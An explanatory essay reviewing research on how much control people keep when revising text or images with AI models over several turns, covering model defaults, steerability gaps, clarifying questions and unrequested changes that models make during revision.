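# Who Controls the Text When People Revise It with AI over Several Turns

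## How a drafting loop works and what control over it would mean

In multi-turn refinement, a person works with an AI model to improve a text or image over several rounds. The person makes a request, the model produces an output, and the person asks for changes or edits the output by hand. For text, the model is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. Most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A drafting loop is the whole cycle of prompting, reading, editing and accepting that ends in a finished piece.

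Observers often take the loop as a sign that the person is in charge, because the person has the last word in each round. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, counts conversations in which the user "iterates on a task" as augmentation rather than automation. Whether the person is in charge depends on what happens inside the loop and on what being in charge means.

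Much writing passes through such loops. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing among its leading uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking. At work, people often use AI for revision. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat from one week in February 2026 and found that almost a quarter were requests to edit text. But in YouGov's 2026 US survey, *Who uses AI to write?*, 51% said they never write with AI, down from 60% a year earlier, while 17% said they did so at least weekly.

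### One pass through the loop

Take an invented case. A tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot, in one line, for a letter to the landlord. The model receives the line together with any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and it generates a letter a word or part of a word at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. The tenant finds the letter stiff and asks for a warmer one. In an ordinary chat the model then writes a second letter from the first word to the last, and the text it conditions on now includes the original request, the first letter and the complaint about stiffness. If hₜ is the conversation up to and including request number t, then draft number t is a sample

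dₜ ~ π(d | hₜ),

where π is the model's distribution over possible texts, and the next history hₜ₊₁ consists of hₜ, the draft dₜ and the new request.

A sentence that the tenant liked in the first letter therefore survives into the second only if the model reproduces it. Models can usually do this, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Some tools avoid the problem by replacing only a passage that the user has marked. The drafts that the tenant rejected also stay in the history, where they continue to affect later ones. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) calls this kind of trouble *context pollution* and proposes letting users edit the conversation itself.

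After the third version, the tenant copies the letter into an email, deletes a sentence about housing law, adds the date of the engineer's visit and sends it. The model has no record of these edits unless the tenant pastes the letter back into the chat. By sending the letter, the tenant accepts every sentence left in it, including any they only skimmed.

Real sessions look much like this. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 100 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words and could prompt OpenAI's GPT5-Mini and edit by hand as they pleased. Of their requests to the model, 38% were for edits and 30% were for full stories. Among the participants, 91% asked for a complete draft at least once, so nearly all of them saw a full story written by the model, whether or not they used it.

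Another kind of loop dispenses with requests. The assistant watches the document and offers a continuation, which the writer accepts, changes or dismisses. Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, describe this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. At step t the document is in state sₜ, the assistant samples a suggestion aₜ from π(a | sₜ), the writer responds with some action uₜ, and the document moves to

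sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ).

The next suggestion depends on sₜ₊₁, which already contains whatever the writer accepted before. Experiments also study people who edit a single draft by hand without further prompting, and models that rewrite a text repeatedly with no human involved. A finding about one of these set-ups may not hold in the others. For example, when a model rewrites a text on its own, nobody is there to restore a lost sentence.

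### Where a model's defaults come from

The tenant's one-line request didn't specify a length or tone, or whether to cite the law or ask for a rent reduction. A letter must have a length and a tone, so the model supplies them. A model default is the wording, tone, structure or stance that a model tends to produce when the user has not specified one. One recurring default in the full drafts that GPT5-Mini wrote for Jo and Raghavan's participants was to open the story with "I woke up".

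Defaults begin with the training data, since a model that learns to predict text will favour what is frequent in it. The developer then tunes the model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on sample answers, and preference optimization makes it more likely to give the sort of answer that raters chose when comparing two. Much of the loss of variety seems to happen at this last stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of a model's outputs and a common form of preference optimization reduced it. After tuning, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, drew answers that all meant roughly the same thing. Some of that agreement is desirable for factual questions, so the comparison between training stages is better evidence about letters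 and stories.

One possible reason that raters' choices narrow a model is typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that feels familiar, which tuning passes on to the model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports this as a partial explanation of why tuned models write less varied text than the untuned models they are built from. Another possible reason is that developers often train a second model to predict raters' choices and then tune the assistant to score well with it. This preference model can pick up quirks that the raters did not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of superficial features of answers correlated at +0.36 with the choices of preference models and at −0.12 with those of people. Both explanations can be true, in which case a model's defaults reflect people's average taste but may also reflect preferences that nobody holds.

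Even an accurate average of people's preferences suits many of them badly. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated individual tastes from about 115,000 votes on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. By its estimates, the best model for 53% of users is not the one that is best for the average user. The votes date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones compared, but there is little reason to think better models would make people's tastes in length and tone more alike.

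Defaults have more room when a request leaves more choices open. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude had to decide for itself in conversations with different outputs, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while the highest scores went to websites, games and presentations, where a short description leaves many choices open. A default is not necessarily a loss to the user, since the tenant may have no view on paragraph length and be glad not to need one.

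### Four senses of being in control

People who call the user "in control" may mean that the user holds a veto: they can reject or change any part of the text, whether or not they do. Fang and colleagues use this sense when they write that "control over state transitions resides entirely with the human author". Their set-up guarantees this kind of control, because no suggestion enters the document without an action by the writer.

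They may mean instead that the user writes the words. The relevant measure is adoption, the share of the final text that comes from the model's output. Adoption varies widely in *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT available. The dataset labels students Lead Authors if they kept little or no generated text, and Collaborators if their essays mixed generated text and their own about evenly. Other students wrote almost nothing in the editor. Another group wrote their own drafts and then replaced them with ChatGPT's rewrite. Adoption may understate this group's control, because their final essays were mostly the model's words but the argument may have been theirs from the start.

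A third meaning of control is steering, which is getting the text to come out as one intends, whoever supplies the words. An executive who dictates the substance of a letter and sends back two versions has steered it without writing a line. Steerability is how well a user with a definite goal can get a model to produce an output it is capable of. There is good evidence that models are fairly steerable. Fradkin and colleagues compared the answers Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to a request with and without a description of the user's tastes in front of it. The version with the description won 68% of the time. But the test covered a single round, and the wins are predictions from their statistical model of user choice rather than judgments by people who read both answers. The result also assumes that somebody can put the user's tastes into words.

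The last kind of control is felt ownership, the user's reported sense that the text is their own, which may not match the other three. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which paragraph-long suggestions improved the quality of people's writing but lowered their sense of owning it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 55 people wrote an essay with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini available to use however they chose. Those who had the model generate much of the text were more likely to report that the result was not in their voice, even though they had a full veto throughout.

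### Swapping the user and swapping the model

None of these four senses gives a way to measure who determined a text, so it helps to define control counterfactually, as how much the final text would have differed if the user's aims had been different. Control in this sense is closest to steering, but it depends on how much the user's aims actually affected the text, not just on how much they could have (steerability), since a user may leave a very steerable model on its defaults.

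To test this definition, one can measure how much the text changes when a different user works with the same model, and how much it changes when the same user works with a different model. Suppose that tenants A and B each write the heating letter with each of two models, and that someone scores the final letters for formality from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
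| User A | 70 | 50 |
| User B | 74 | 54 |

Switching tenants changes the formality score by 4 points with either model, while switching models changes it by 20 points for either tenant. The four scores have a variance of 104, of which 4 comes from the difference between tenants and 100 from the difference between models, so the choice of model accounts for about 96% of the variation in formality.

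The table alone can't show how much control the tenants had, because it doesn't include what they were aiming for. If A was aiming for 70 and B for 74, both got exactly what they wanted with model 1, and their letters are alike because their aims were. (With model 2, both fell 20 points short.) If A was aiming for 40 and B for 80, the models removed nine tenths of the difference between them, reducing a 40-point gap in aims to a 4-point gap in the letters. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what the users wanted that comes from somewhere other than the final text.

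Formality is also only one dimension of a letter. The tenant supplies facts such as the broken boiler and the landlord's name, so swapping the user would change them completely, while swapping the model would change almost nothing. A user can therefore have almost total control over what a letter reports but only slight control over how it sounds.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran something close to this test, with prompts in place of users. In December 2025 they gave 12 models, among them GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten differently worded requests for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 responses to each combination. They then split each score into parts:

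Y = μ + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + ε.

Here μ is the overall average, the product term covers prompts that work better with some models than others, and ε is the variation left when the same model answers the same prompt again. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt explained 36% of the variance and the model 41%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and the model 51%. The prompts had tried to influence originality but had not specified how many ideas to produce. The wording of a prompt therefore mattered nearly as much as the choice of model when it addressed the quality being measured, but the model's default mattered much more when it didn't.

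These percentages depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten were minor variants of the basic request, including one that only added typing errors, and a more varied set would probably have given the prompt a larger share. The prompting was also one-shot, with no human reading a response and asking again. Jo and Raghavan come closer to making the first comparison in a real drafting loop. They kept the model fixed and randomly assigned the users' aims, paying some participants for originality and others for technical quality. Those paid for originality copied less of the model's text word for word, so the users' aims did affect the result.

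### The argument for user control

The belief that iteration keeps the user in charge can now be set out as an argument.

1. The user can change anything in the text.
2. The user's requests bring the text closer to the user's aim.
3. Revisions leave the rest of the text alone.
4. Users examine what they accept.
5. Users judge it by standards that the model did not set.

So the user controls the result, and human oversight is preserved. Human oversight here means that a person has the knowledge and ability to examine, correct or stop what an AI system produces, and actually uses them. Legal and philosophical accounts of it are more exacting.

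Premise 1 is rarely disputed for chatbots and text editors, but it isn't enough to establish control. The tenant can strike out anything they dislike, so whatever remains has their consent. Suppose that tenant A would be content to send any letter that scores between 45 and 75 for formality. Letters at 50 and 70 both pass, so A strikes out nothing, and the 20-point difference comes from the model. A veto keeps the text within the range the user will tolerate, but it doesn't determine where in that range the text ends up. Premises 2 to 5 are meant to connect the user's aims to that outcome.

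Those premises are not equally important, and some can make up for the failure of others. If requests fail to bring the text closer to the aim, a determined user can still edit it by hand. If revisions change passages that nobody asked to change, a user who rereads the whole draft can restore them, so a failure of premise 3 does the most harm when premise 4 also fails. But no other premise makes up for a failure of premise 5. A user whose idea of a good letter has shifted toward what the model writes will approve the draft however carefully they read it.

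People often draw a conclusion about groups from the same picture, and for that they need a further premise:

6. If each user controls their own text, the differences between people survive.

How plausible this is depends on what control means. Under the counterfactual definition, it is almost trivially true, because texts that follow their users' aims will differ wherever the aims do. If control means only a veto, the claim is much weaker. A thousand tenants could each approve a letter to their landlord and find nothing to strike out, yet the letters could all be in nearly the same voice.

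## Whether repeated requests bring users closer to what they want

According to premise 2, a user's requests bring the text closer to the user's aim. This is hard to test because a disappointing draft can have two causes. The model may be unable to write the letter the tenant wants, or the tenant may have failed to steer a model that could write it.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two with a simple identity. Let r be a function that scores any output by how well it serves a particular user. Let X be the set of all possible outputs, S the set that the model can produce, and h the output that the user ends up with. If r*(X) and r*(S) are the highest scores available in each set, then

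r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)].

The first bracket is the producibility gap, the shortfall that arises because the model can't produce the best possible result. The second is the steerability gap, the shortfall that arises because the user doesn't get the best result the model can produce. Suppose the best possible letter would score 10 for the tenant, the best letter the model can write would score 9, and the tenant ends up with one that scores 5. The 5-point shortfall consists of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 4. A more capable model that is no easier to direct could recover only the 1 point.

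The two gaps can also move in opposite directions. A program that always prints the same letter has no steerability gap, since every user gets the best letter it can produce, but the program is useless to almost everyone.

### Copying an image that the model made

Researchers can measure the steerability gap only if they know what the user wants and are sure that the model can produce it. Vafa and colleagues met both conditions by taking an image a model had generated and asking people to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already made the image, the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the goal and the user's result is the steerability gap.

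They ran this task on 10 text-to-image models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Their 277 participants worked toward 554 goal images, with five attempts at each, and saw every result before rewriting the prompt. Other people then judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory as substitutes for the goal and were very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Luma's Photon Flash, so with some models four rounds of rewriting led to no detectable progress.

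Bad descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges thought 54% of first prompts matched the goal image better than they matched the image the model made from them, which means those users had asked for roughly the right thing and the model had made something else.

Users don't have to keep their last attempt, so their best one is also worth comparing with their first. By an automatic measure of similarity, users' best attempts scored 23% higher than their first ones on average. But having several tries helps even if users learn nothing from them. If five attempts were independent draws of the same average quality, the fifth would have a 50% chance of beating the first, while the best of the five would have an 80% chance.

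To estimate how much of the gain was of this kind, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, only the user's first prompt from each of 100 sessions. It wrote variations without seeing the goal or any of the images. The best variation achieved 52% of the human improvement when GPT-4o made as many rewrites as the user had, and 87% when it made 20.

The baseline makes some use of the goal, because the similarity measure picked the best image by comparing each one with the goal. The result therefore suggests that about half of the users' gain came from having several images to choose from, and the rest from rewriting their requests in response to what they saw. Choosing is still a way of steering, since a user with a different goal would have kept a different image, but it doesn't require good requests.

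A smaller study applied the method to text. Participants saw a news headline and a stylized version that one of five language models had made from it, and they had five prompts to get the model to recreate the stylized version from the original. Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. They judged the model's last headline closer to the goal than its first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. Participants weren't allowed to use the goal headline's own words, because they could then have dictated it. The study therefore tested how far people get by description alone, whereas writers revising a draft can usually type in the missing phrase themselves. Hand edits also restore more variety between writers than further prompting does.

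### Where users do make progress

The models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated the copying task on 2026 systems. Several related experiments, one with much newer models, give a more favourable picture of users.

*ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023), the oldest of these studies, recorded 51,026 attempts by players of an online game to match target images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. A single change to a prompt improved the result only 48.6% of the time, but average scores rose from 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100. This could happen if players abandoned the changes that failed and built on the ones that worked. The game helped them do this by showing a similarity score after every attempt, which people don't get when writing a letter.

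Users also adapt to the model they are given. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people had ten tries at copying a target image. Those randomly assigned to DALL-E 3 came closer than those assigned to DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement. The other half came from how people wrote prompts when they had the better model. Their prompts were 24% longer, and they more often refined an earlier prompt instead of starting again.

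For a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, which cut the newer model's advantage by 58%. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. A language model's variations had helped in the blind-rewriting test because only the best one counted, but here GPT-4's rewrites replaced the users' own prompts, and users could not reject them.

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study most similar to the copying task. Vibe coding means having a model write software from plain-language instructions. Participants looked at a picture of an animal and told GPT-5 how to write code that would draw it. In each of 15 rounds, a person chose the better of the last two drawings and then gave the next instruction. Independent raters found that the drawings grew more like the target, with a relative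 improvement of 23.4%. A different person usually took over each round, but people who worked alone also made progress.

When GPT-5 gave the instructions and made the choices itself, the drawings became less like the target over time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no progress in that role. GPT-5 wrote the drawing code in every case and the first drawings were about equally good, so the difference must have come from the guidance. This is the best evidence for premise 2 on a fairly recent model. However, the target pictures did not come from the drawing code, so the experiment can't separate steerability from producibility.

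Hu and colleagues also tested which part of the guidance mattered. When they removed the choice between versions, so that every new drawing replaced the old one, the average final rating of drawings guided by people fell from about 2.70 to 2.26. When people gave the instructions and GPT-5 chose between versions, the rating was 2.88, statistically no different from the all-human result. Being able to go back to an earlier version clearly helped, whether a person or GPT-5 decided when to do so, but GPT-5 was a poor substitute for people in giving instructions.

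### Vague requests and targeted ones

The human instructions in that experiment averaged 18 words and mostly named something to change. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the target in great detail. Capping them at 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help, so their length was not the problem. The human instructions may have worked better because they identified what was wrong with the current drawing.

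Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague requests with specific ones, using a script in place of a human. They gave four models 50 tasks in each of three fields (scientific ideas, programming and mathematics), then repeated the same request eleven times after the first answer. The vague requests were phrases such as "make it better". The specific ones asked for a particular change: more novel or more practical ideas, faster or more readable code, a more detailed solution or a different method.

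The targeted requests mostly shifted the quality they named. Asking for practicality brought Claude Sonnet 4's ideas close to full marks for feasibility by turn 8, while asking for novelty raised originality in the early turns and lowered feasibility later. In mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 6.9% of problems at the first attempt. After eleven requests to elaborate on each step, it solved about 82%. The vague requests "make it better" and "improve it" raised the rate much less, to 44% and 34%.

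In programming, further requests tended to make the code worse. The stronger models did best on their first attempt, when Claude passed the tests up to 90% of the time, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Claude's programs also grew to more than 40 times their original length when the requests were vague. Targeted requests could also make code worse. Asking for speed lowered the rating of how well Claude's code suited the size of the problem from 9.34 to 2.44.

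These collapses probably exaggerate what happens in a chat. At each turn the model received only its last output and the new request, not the original task, so its revisions could easily drift from the code's purpose. The contrast between vague and targeted requests is more reliable, because both kinds were tested under the same limitation.

Newer models are very good at acting on feedback that says exactly what is missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, including law and humanities essays, and marked each answer against a checklist of about ten criteria. Over five turns with no guidance, the share of problems on which GPT-5 met every criterion rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. When each new request listed the criteria that the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's share rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. When the requests could mention only half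 of the criteria, models fixed those and struggled with the rest. No human took part in this test either. The feedback came from the checklist, so it represents a user who knows exactly what is wrong with every draft.

Meeting requests one at a time can also make the whole result worse. In *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), a test on scientific diagrams, users disclosed further requirements over several turns. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 raised its score for meeting requirements from 25.0 to 88.5. Some of this rise is automatic, since the first diagram could hardly satisfy requirements not yet mentioned. Over the same turns, the model's score for diagram quality fell from 41.6 to 22.4, perhaps partly because it made changes that users hadn't requested.

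### When revising makes no difference

*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking for revisions helped real users working with a current model, and found no benefit. Each of the 300 participants chose a goal of walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. Claude Sonnet 5 built a small app for 240 of them to help with their goal, and the other 60 received a standard app. The researchers randomly varied whether Claude saw what the participant had written about their interests and motivations, and whether the participant could ask for up to three revisions.

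The option to revise improved none of the eleven outcomes, which included satisfaction, felt ownership and perceived choice. The largest difference, in people's intention to change their behaviour, was 0.28 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.69. With 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a small or moderate benefit.

People who revised more were also less satisfied with the result. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.00 among those who asked for one revision, 4.81 for two and 3.72 for three. People whose first app suited them badly had more reason to keep asking, so these averages don't show that revising did harm. Ahmed and colleagues lean toward this explanation because ratings of the app fell with the number of revisions, while people's sense of agency and choice did not.

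The way the revisions worked may explain much of the null result. Claude rebuilt the whole app each time from the original plan and the latest request, without seeing the current app or any earlier request. A second revision could therefore undo the first, and one participant said they had liked the second version best. This problem is less likely in a chat that keeps its history. The study also asked how people felt about the app and their goal, but did not measure whether the revisions had brought the app closer to what they had in mind. It is good evidence that the option to revise doesn't guarantee a better experience, but it provides little evidence about whether well-chosen requests get users what they want.

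Some participants found it hard to convey to the model what they wanted, and they had only an empty text box to do it with. A better memory would not solve this difficulty.

### The cost of putting a goal into words

The more specific a goal is, the more effort it takes to describe. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of instructing computers in natural language, illustrates this with pictures of dogs. "Dogs with a grass background" is an easy request, and asking for Dalmatians takes only one different word. But describing a particular frame of Disney's *101 Dalmatians* completely would take more effort than drawing or filming it. The paper also cites a 2023 dataset by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which people's prompts to the image generator Midjourney became longer and more complex as they made more attempts.

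Only the full text of a letter describes it completely. A tenant who specified every word would have written the letter without help, so anyone who uses a model leaves some details unstated. It is hard to know which of those details matter.

It also takes skill to work out why a draft is wrong. In the survey reported in *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), many students endorsed revising their prompts, but some said they had supplied extensive detail without getting the answer they intended, and others said repeated revisions had made the exchange less coherent. The paper concludes that being willing to revise is different from being able to diagnose why the answer doesn't match what was intended. The tenant may ask for a warmer letter when a legal threat in the second paragraph is what bothers them, and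 the model can do as asked but leave the threat in.

People can often recognize what they can't describe, as *PolyGandr* (2026) notes in proposing a way to steer models by example. Vafa and colleagues tested this idea with 500 people. Some participants wrote only one prompt. Then, in each round, the program showed them two variations of the current image, and they picked one or kept what they had.

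| Average gain in similarity to the goal | Ordinary images | Geometric tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing among trained variations | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Choosing among the trained variations produced more than twice as much improvement as rewriting prompts. Even choosing among random variations produced more improvement than rewriting. Training with simulated users taught the program when to propose large changes and when to propose small ones. The advantage was somewhat greater for the tile patterns, which are harder to put into words.

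These results all come from one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. A newer model that follows prompts more faithfully might narrow the difference. Users who choose among suggestions are also limited to the options they are offered. If every suggested letter is formal, a tenant who wants an informal one can only pick the least formal.

People seem to use choices when a tool offers them. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports on 64 people using a tool that asked them visual questions about the image they wanted. They edited the written requirements directly in only 13% of their interactions, but the tool was designed around the questions.

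An assistant can also ask questions in words, though only some are useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. Suppose the tenant is equally likely to want a repair or a rent reduction. A letter written for the right aim scores 10, one written for the wrong aim scores 2, and a compromise scores 7 either way. Without asking, the assistant does best to write the compromise, because guessing the aim would score 6 on average. If it asks which aim the tenant has, it can score 10, so that question is worth 3 points. A question about paragraph length is worth nothing if the tenant would be equally happy with any length.

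Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask more valuable questions about images. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped participants match a reference image significantly better than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. Participants had left useful details out of their requests but could evidently supply them when asked.

### Goals that form during the writing

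Much of the best evidence on premise 2 comes from people copying a picture in front of them. This makes steering look harder than it is in one respect, because a copyist has to get every detail right, while the tenant doesn't care about most details of the letter. Many letters would score close to the tenant's maximum in the formula, and the tenant only needs to reach one of them. So the 60% of unsatisfactory attempts probably overstates how often ordinary users fail.

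Copying is easier in other ways. The copyist can check each attempt against the goal and see what is still wrong, while the tenant can compare each draft only with a rough idea of the letter. The goals in the study by Vafa and colleagues were also images that the model had produced from ordinary captions, so they were the kind it readily makes. Someone who wants a text that the model can write but seldom does has to move it further from its defaults.

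A writer's goal may also change during revision, which can't happen when the goal is a fixed picture. Reading the first draft may make the tenant realize that they want to ask for a rent reduction, and a final letter far from their original idea would then be a success. But a changing goal can also make weak steering look effective. Suppose the tenant first wants a formality of 40 out of 100, and the first letter comes out at 70. Five requests later, the letter is at 65, and the tenant has got used to its tone and now wants 62. The gap between letter and goal has shrunk by 27 points, from 30 to 3, but only 5 of those points come from changes to the letter. The other 22 come from the change in what the tenant wants.

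## What models change without being asked

A tenant who asks for a warmer letter may get one that is warmer but no longer gives the landlord a deadline for the repair. Losing the deadline is an unrequested change, which is any change in meaning, tone or content that the user did not ask for. According to premise 3, revisions leave the rest of the text alone, so such changes should be rare.

To count unrequested changes, researchers need to know what a request covered. "Make it warmer" plainly permits a friendlier opening, but people could disagree about whether it permits softening the deadline. To get around this, researchers can compare the model's revision with a person's revision of the same draft, or set tasks that have only one correct result.

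### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues used the first approach in part of their study, but they began with a trial in which people wrote from scratch. In that trial, 55 participants could use gpt-4o-mini, and a control group of 45 wrote without a model. Everyone answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?"

The researchers set the rule for separating light users from heavy ones before analysing the results. Participants counted as light users if they reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their essay and their chat transcripts confirmed this. This gave 28 light users and 27 heavy ones. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the control essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users'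 essays would have been.

One transcript suggests how this could happen. A participant asked gpt-4o-mini how money leads to happiness, and the reply opened with the caveats that the relationship is complex and that money does not guarantee happiness. The participant, a light user, borrowed some arguments but still wrote an essay in favour of money. Someone who had pasted in the reply would have submitted a neutral essay.

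But the trial can't establish that heavy use caused the neutrality. The researchers randomized access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money had more reason to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 participants with access to the control group would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect. If light users were neutral as often as the control group, the overall increase would be about 34% instead of 69%.

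The trial is also weak evidence about revision, because many heavy users had the model write the essay and so had no earlier draft for it to preserve.

### The same drafts revised by students and by models

The second part of the study started from finished drafts in a 2021 dataset, which predates ChatGPT. In that dataset, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT5-Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. Each model revised each draft in one step and no person corrected the output, so this part of the study tests a single revision rather than drafting over several turns.

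The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, e(d), and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. If d₁ is the draft and d₂ the revision, the shift is

e(d₂) − e(d₁).

The length of this arrow shows how far the text moved, and its direction shows where. The students' own revisions had short arrows that pointed in many directions. The models' general revisions had longer arrows that pointed mostly the same way, toward a region where no student's essay had been. All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, which is hard to explain as random error.

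The size of the change to an essay depended heavily on the instruction. By one embedding model, and without the expert's comments, grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT5-Mini. Under the instruction that Abdulhai and colleagues label "minimal", the shifts were 0.347 for Gemini and 0.240 for GPT5-Mini. That instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a complete rewrite. The larger shifts are therefore little evidence for their claim that models make big changes even when asked for small ones.

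The grammar instruction is a fairer test, but the expert's comments complicate it. They covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them with a request to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. In measurements with a second embedding model, adding the comments roughly tripled how far grammar edits shifted the meaning, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT5-Mini. The expert had arguably requested some of that extra change. Models that received only the grammar instruction stayed fairly close to the original meaning on average.

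An average can hide serious changes to single sentences, though. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their lasting drawbacks. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready, at least until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, removed the "perhaps" and added a condition. An embedding would probably place the two versions close together because they share a topic and most of their words.

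In another essay, a student concluded that self-driving cars would do society more harm than good and that the effort would be better spent on ordinary cars and driver education. GPT5-Mini was asked to correct the grammar, but it also changed the argument by limiting the harm to "the near term" and recommending that careful tests of the technology continue.

The general revisions also changed the style. The models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and used many more adjectives, whereas the students changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. The models also tended to replace arguments from personal experience with statistics and logic, and they used more emotional language, both positive and negative.

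The students are an imperfect benchmark for how much a revision should change. Rewriting is hard work, and some of them may have kept sentences they would have improved with more time. The amount the models change is therefore weaker evidence against them than the direction their changes share.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for effects in professional writing, using 18,000 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews commented less often on clarity and more often on reproducibility and scalability. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. This difference is 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, not the full point reported in the paper's abstract. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so the papers'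 quality can't explain the differences. But reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows what they asked the model to write.

### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

Tasks with one correct result don't need a human benchmark. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a test called DELEGATE-52 from pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. One pair has a model split a charity's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original accounts.

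Let s be the original document and M(s, x) the model's output when it applies instruction x to s. The model produces t = M(s, x). In a fresh session, it then applies the reverse instruction x′ to t and produces ŝ = M(t, x′). The score is the similarity between s and ŝ, from 0 to 100. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions, with each round trip starting from the output of the last. No human took part.

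The test covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and sheet music. Each domain has its own program for measuring similarity. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows the average scores of five of them and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

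| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

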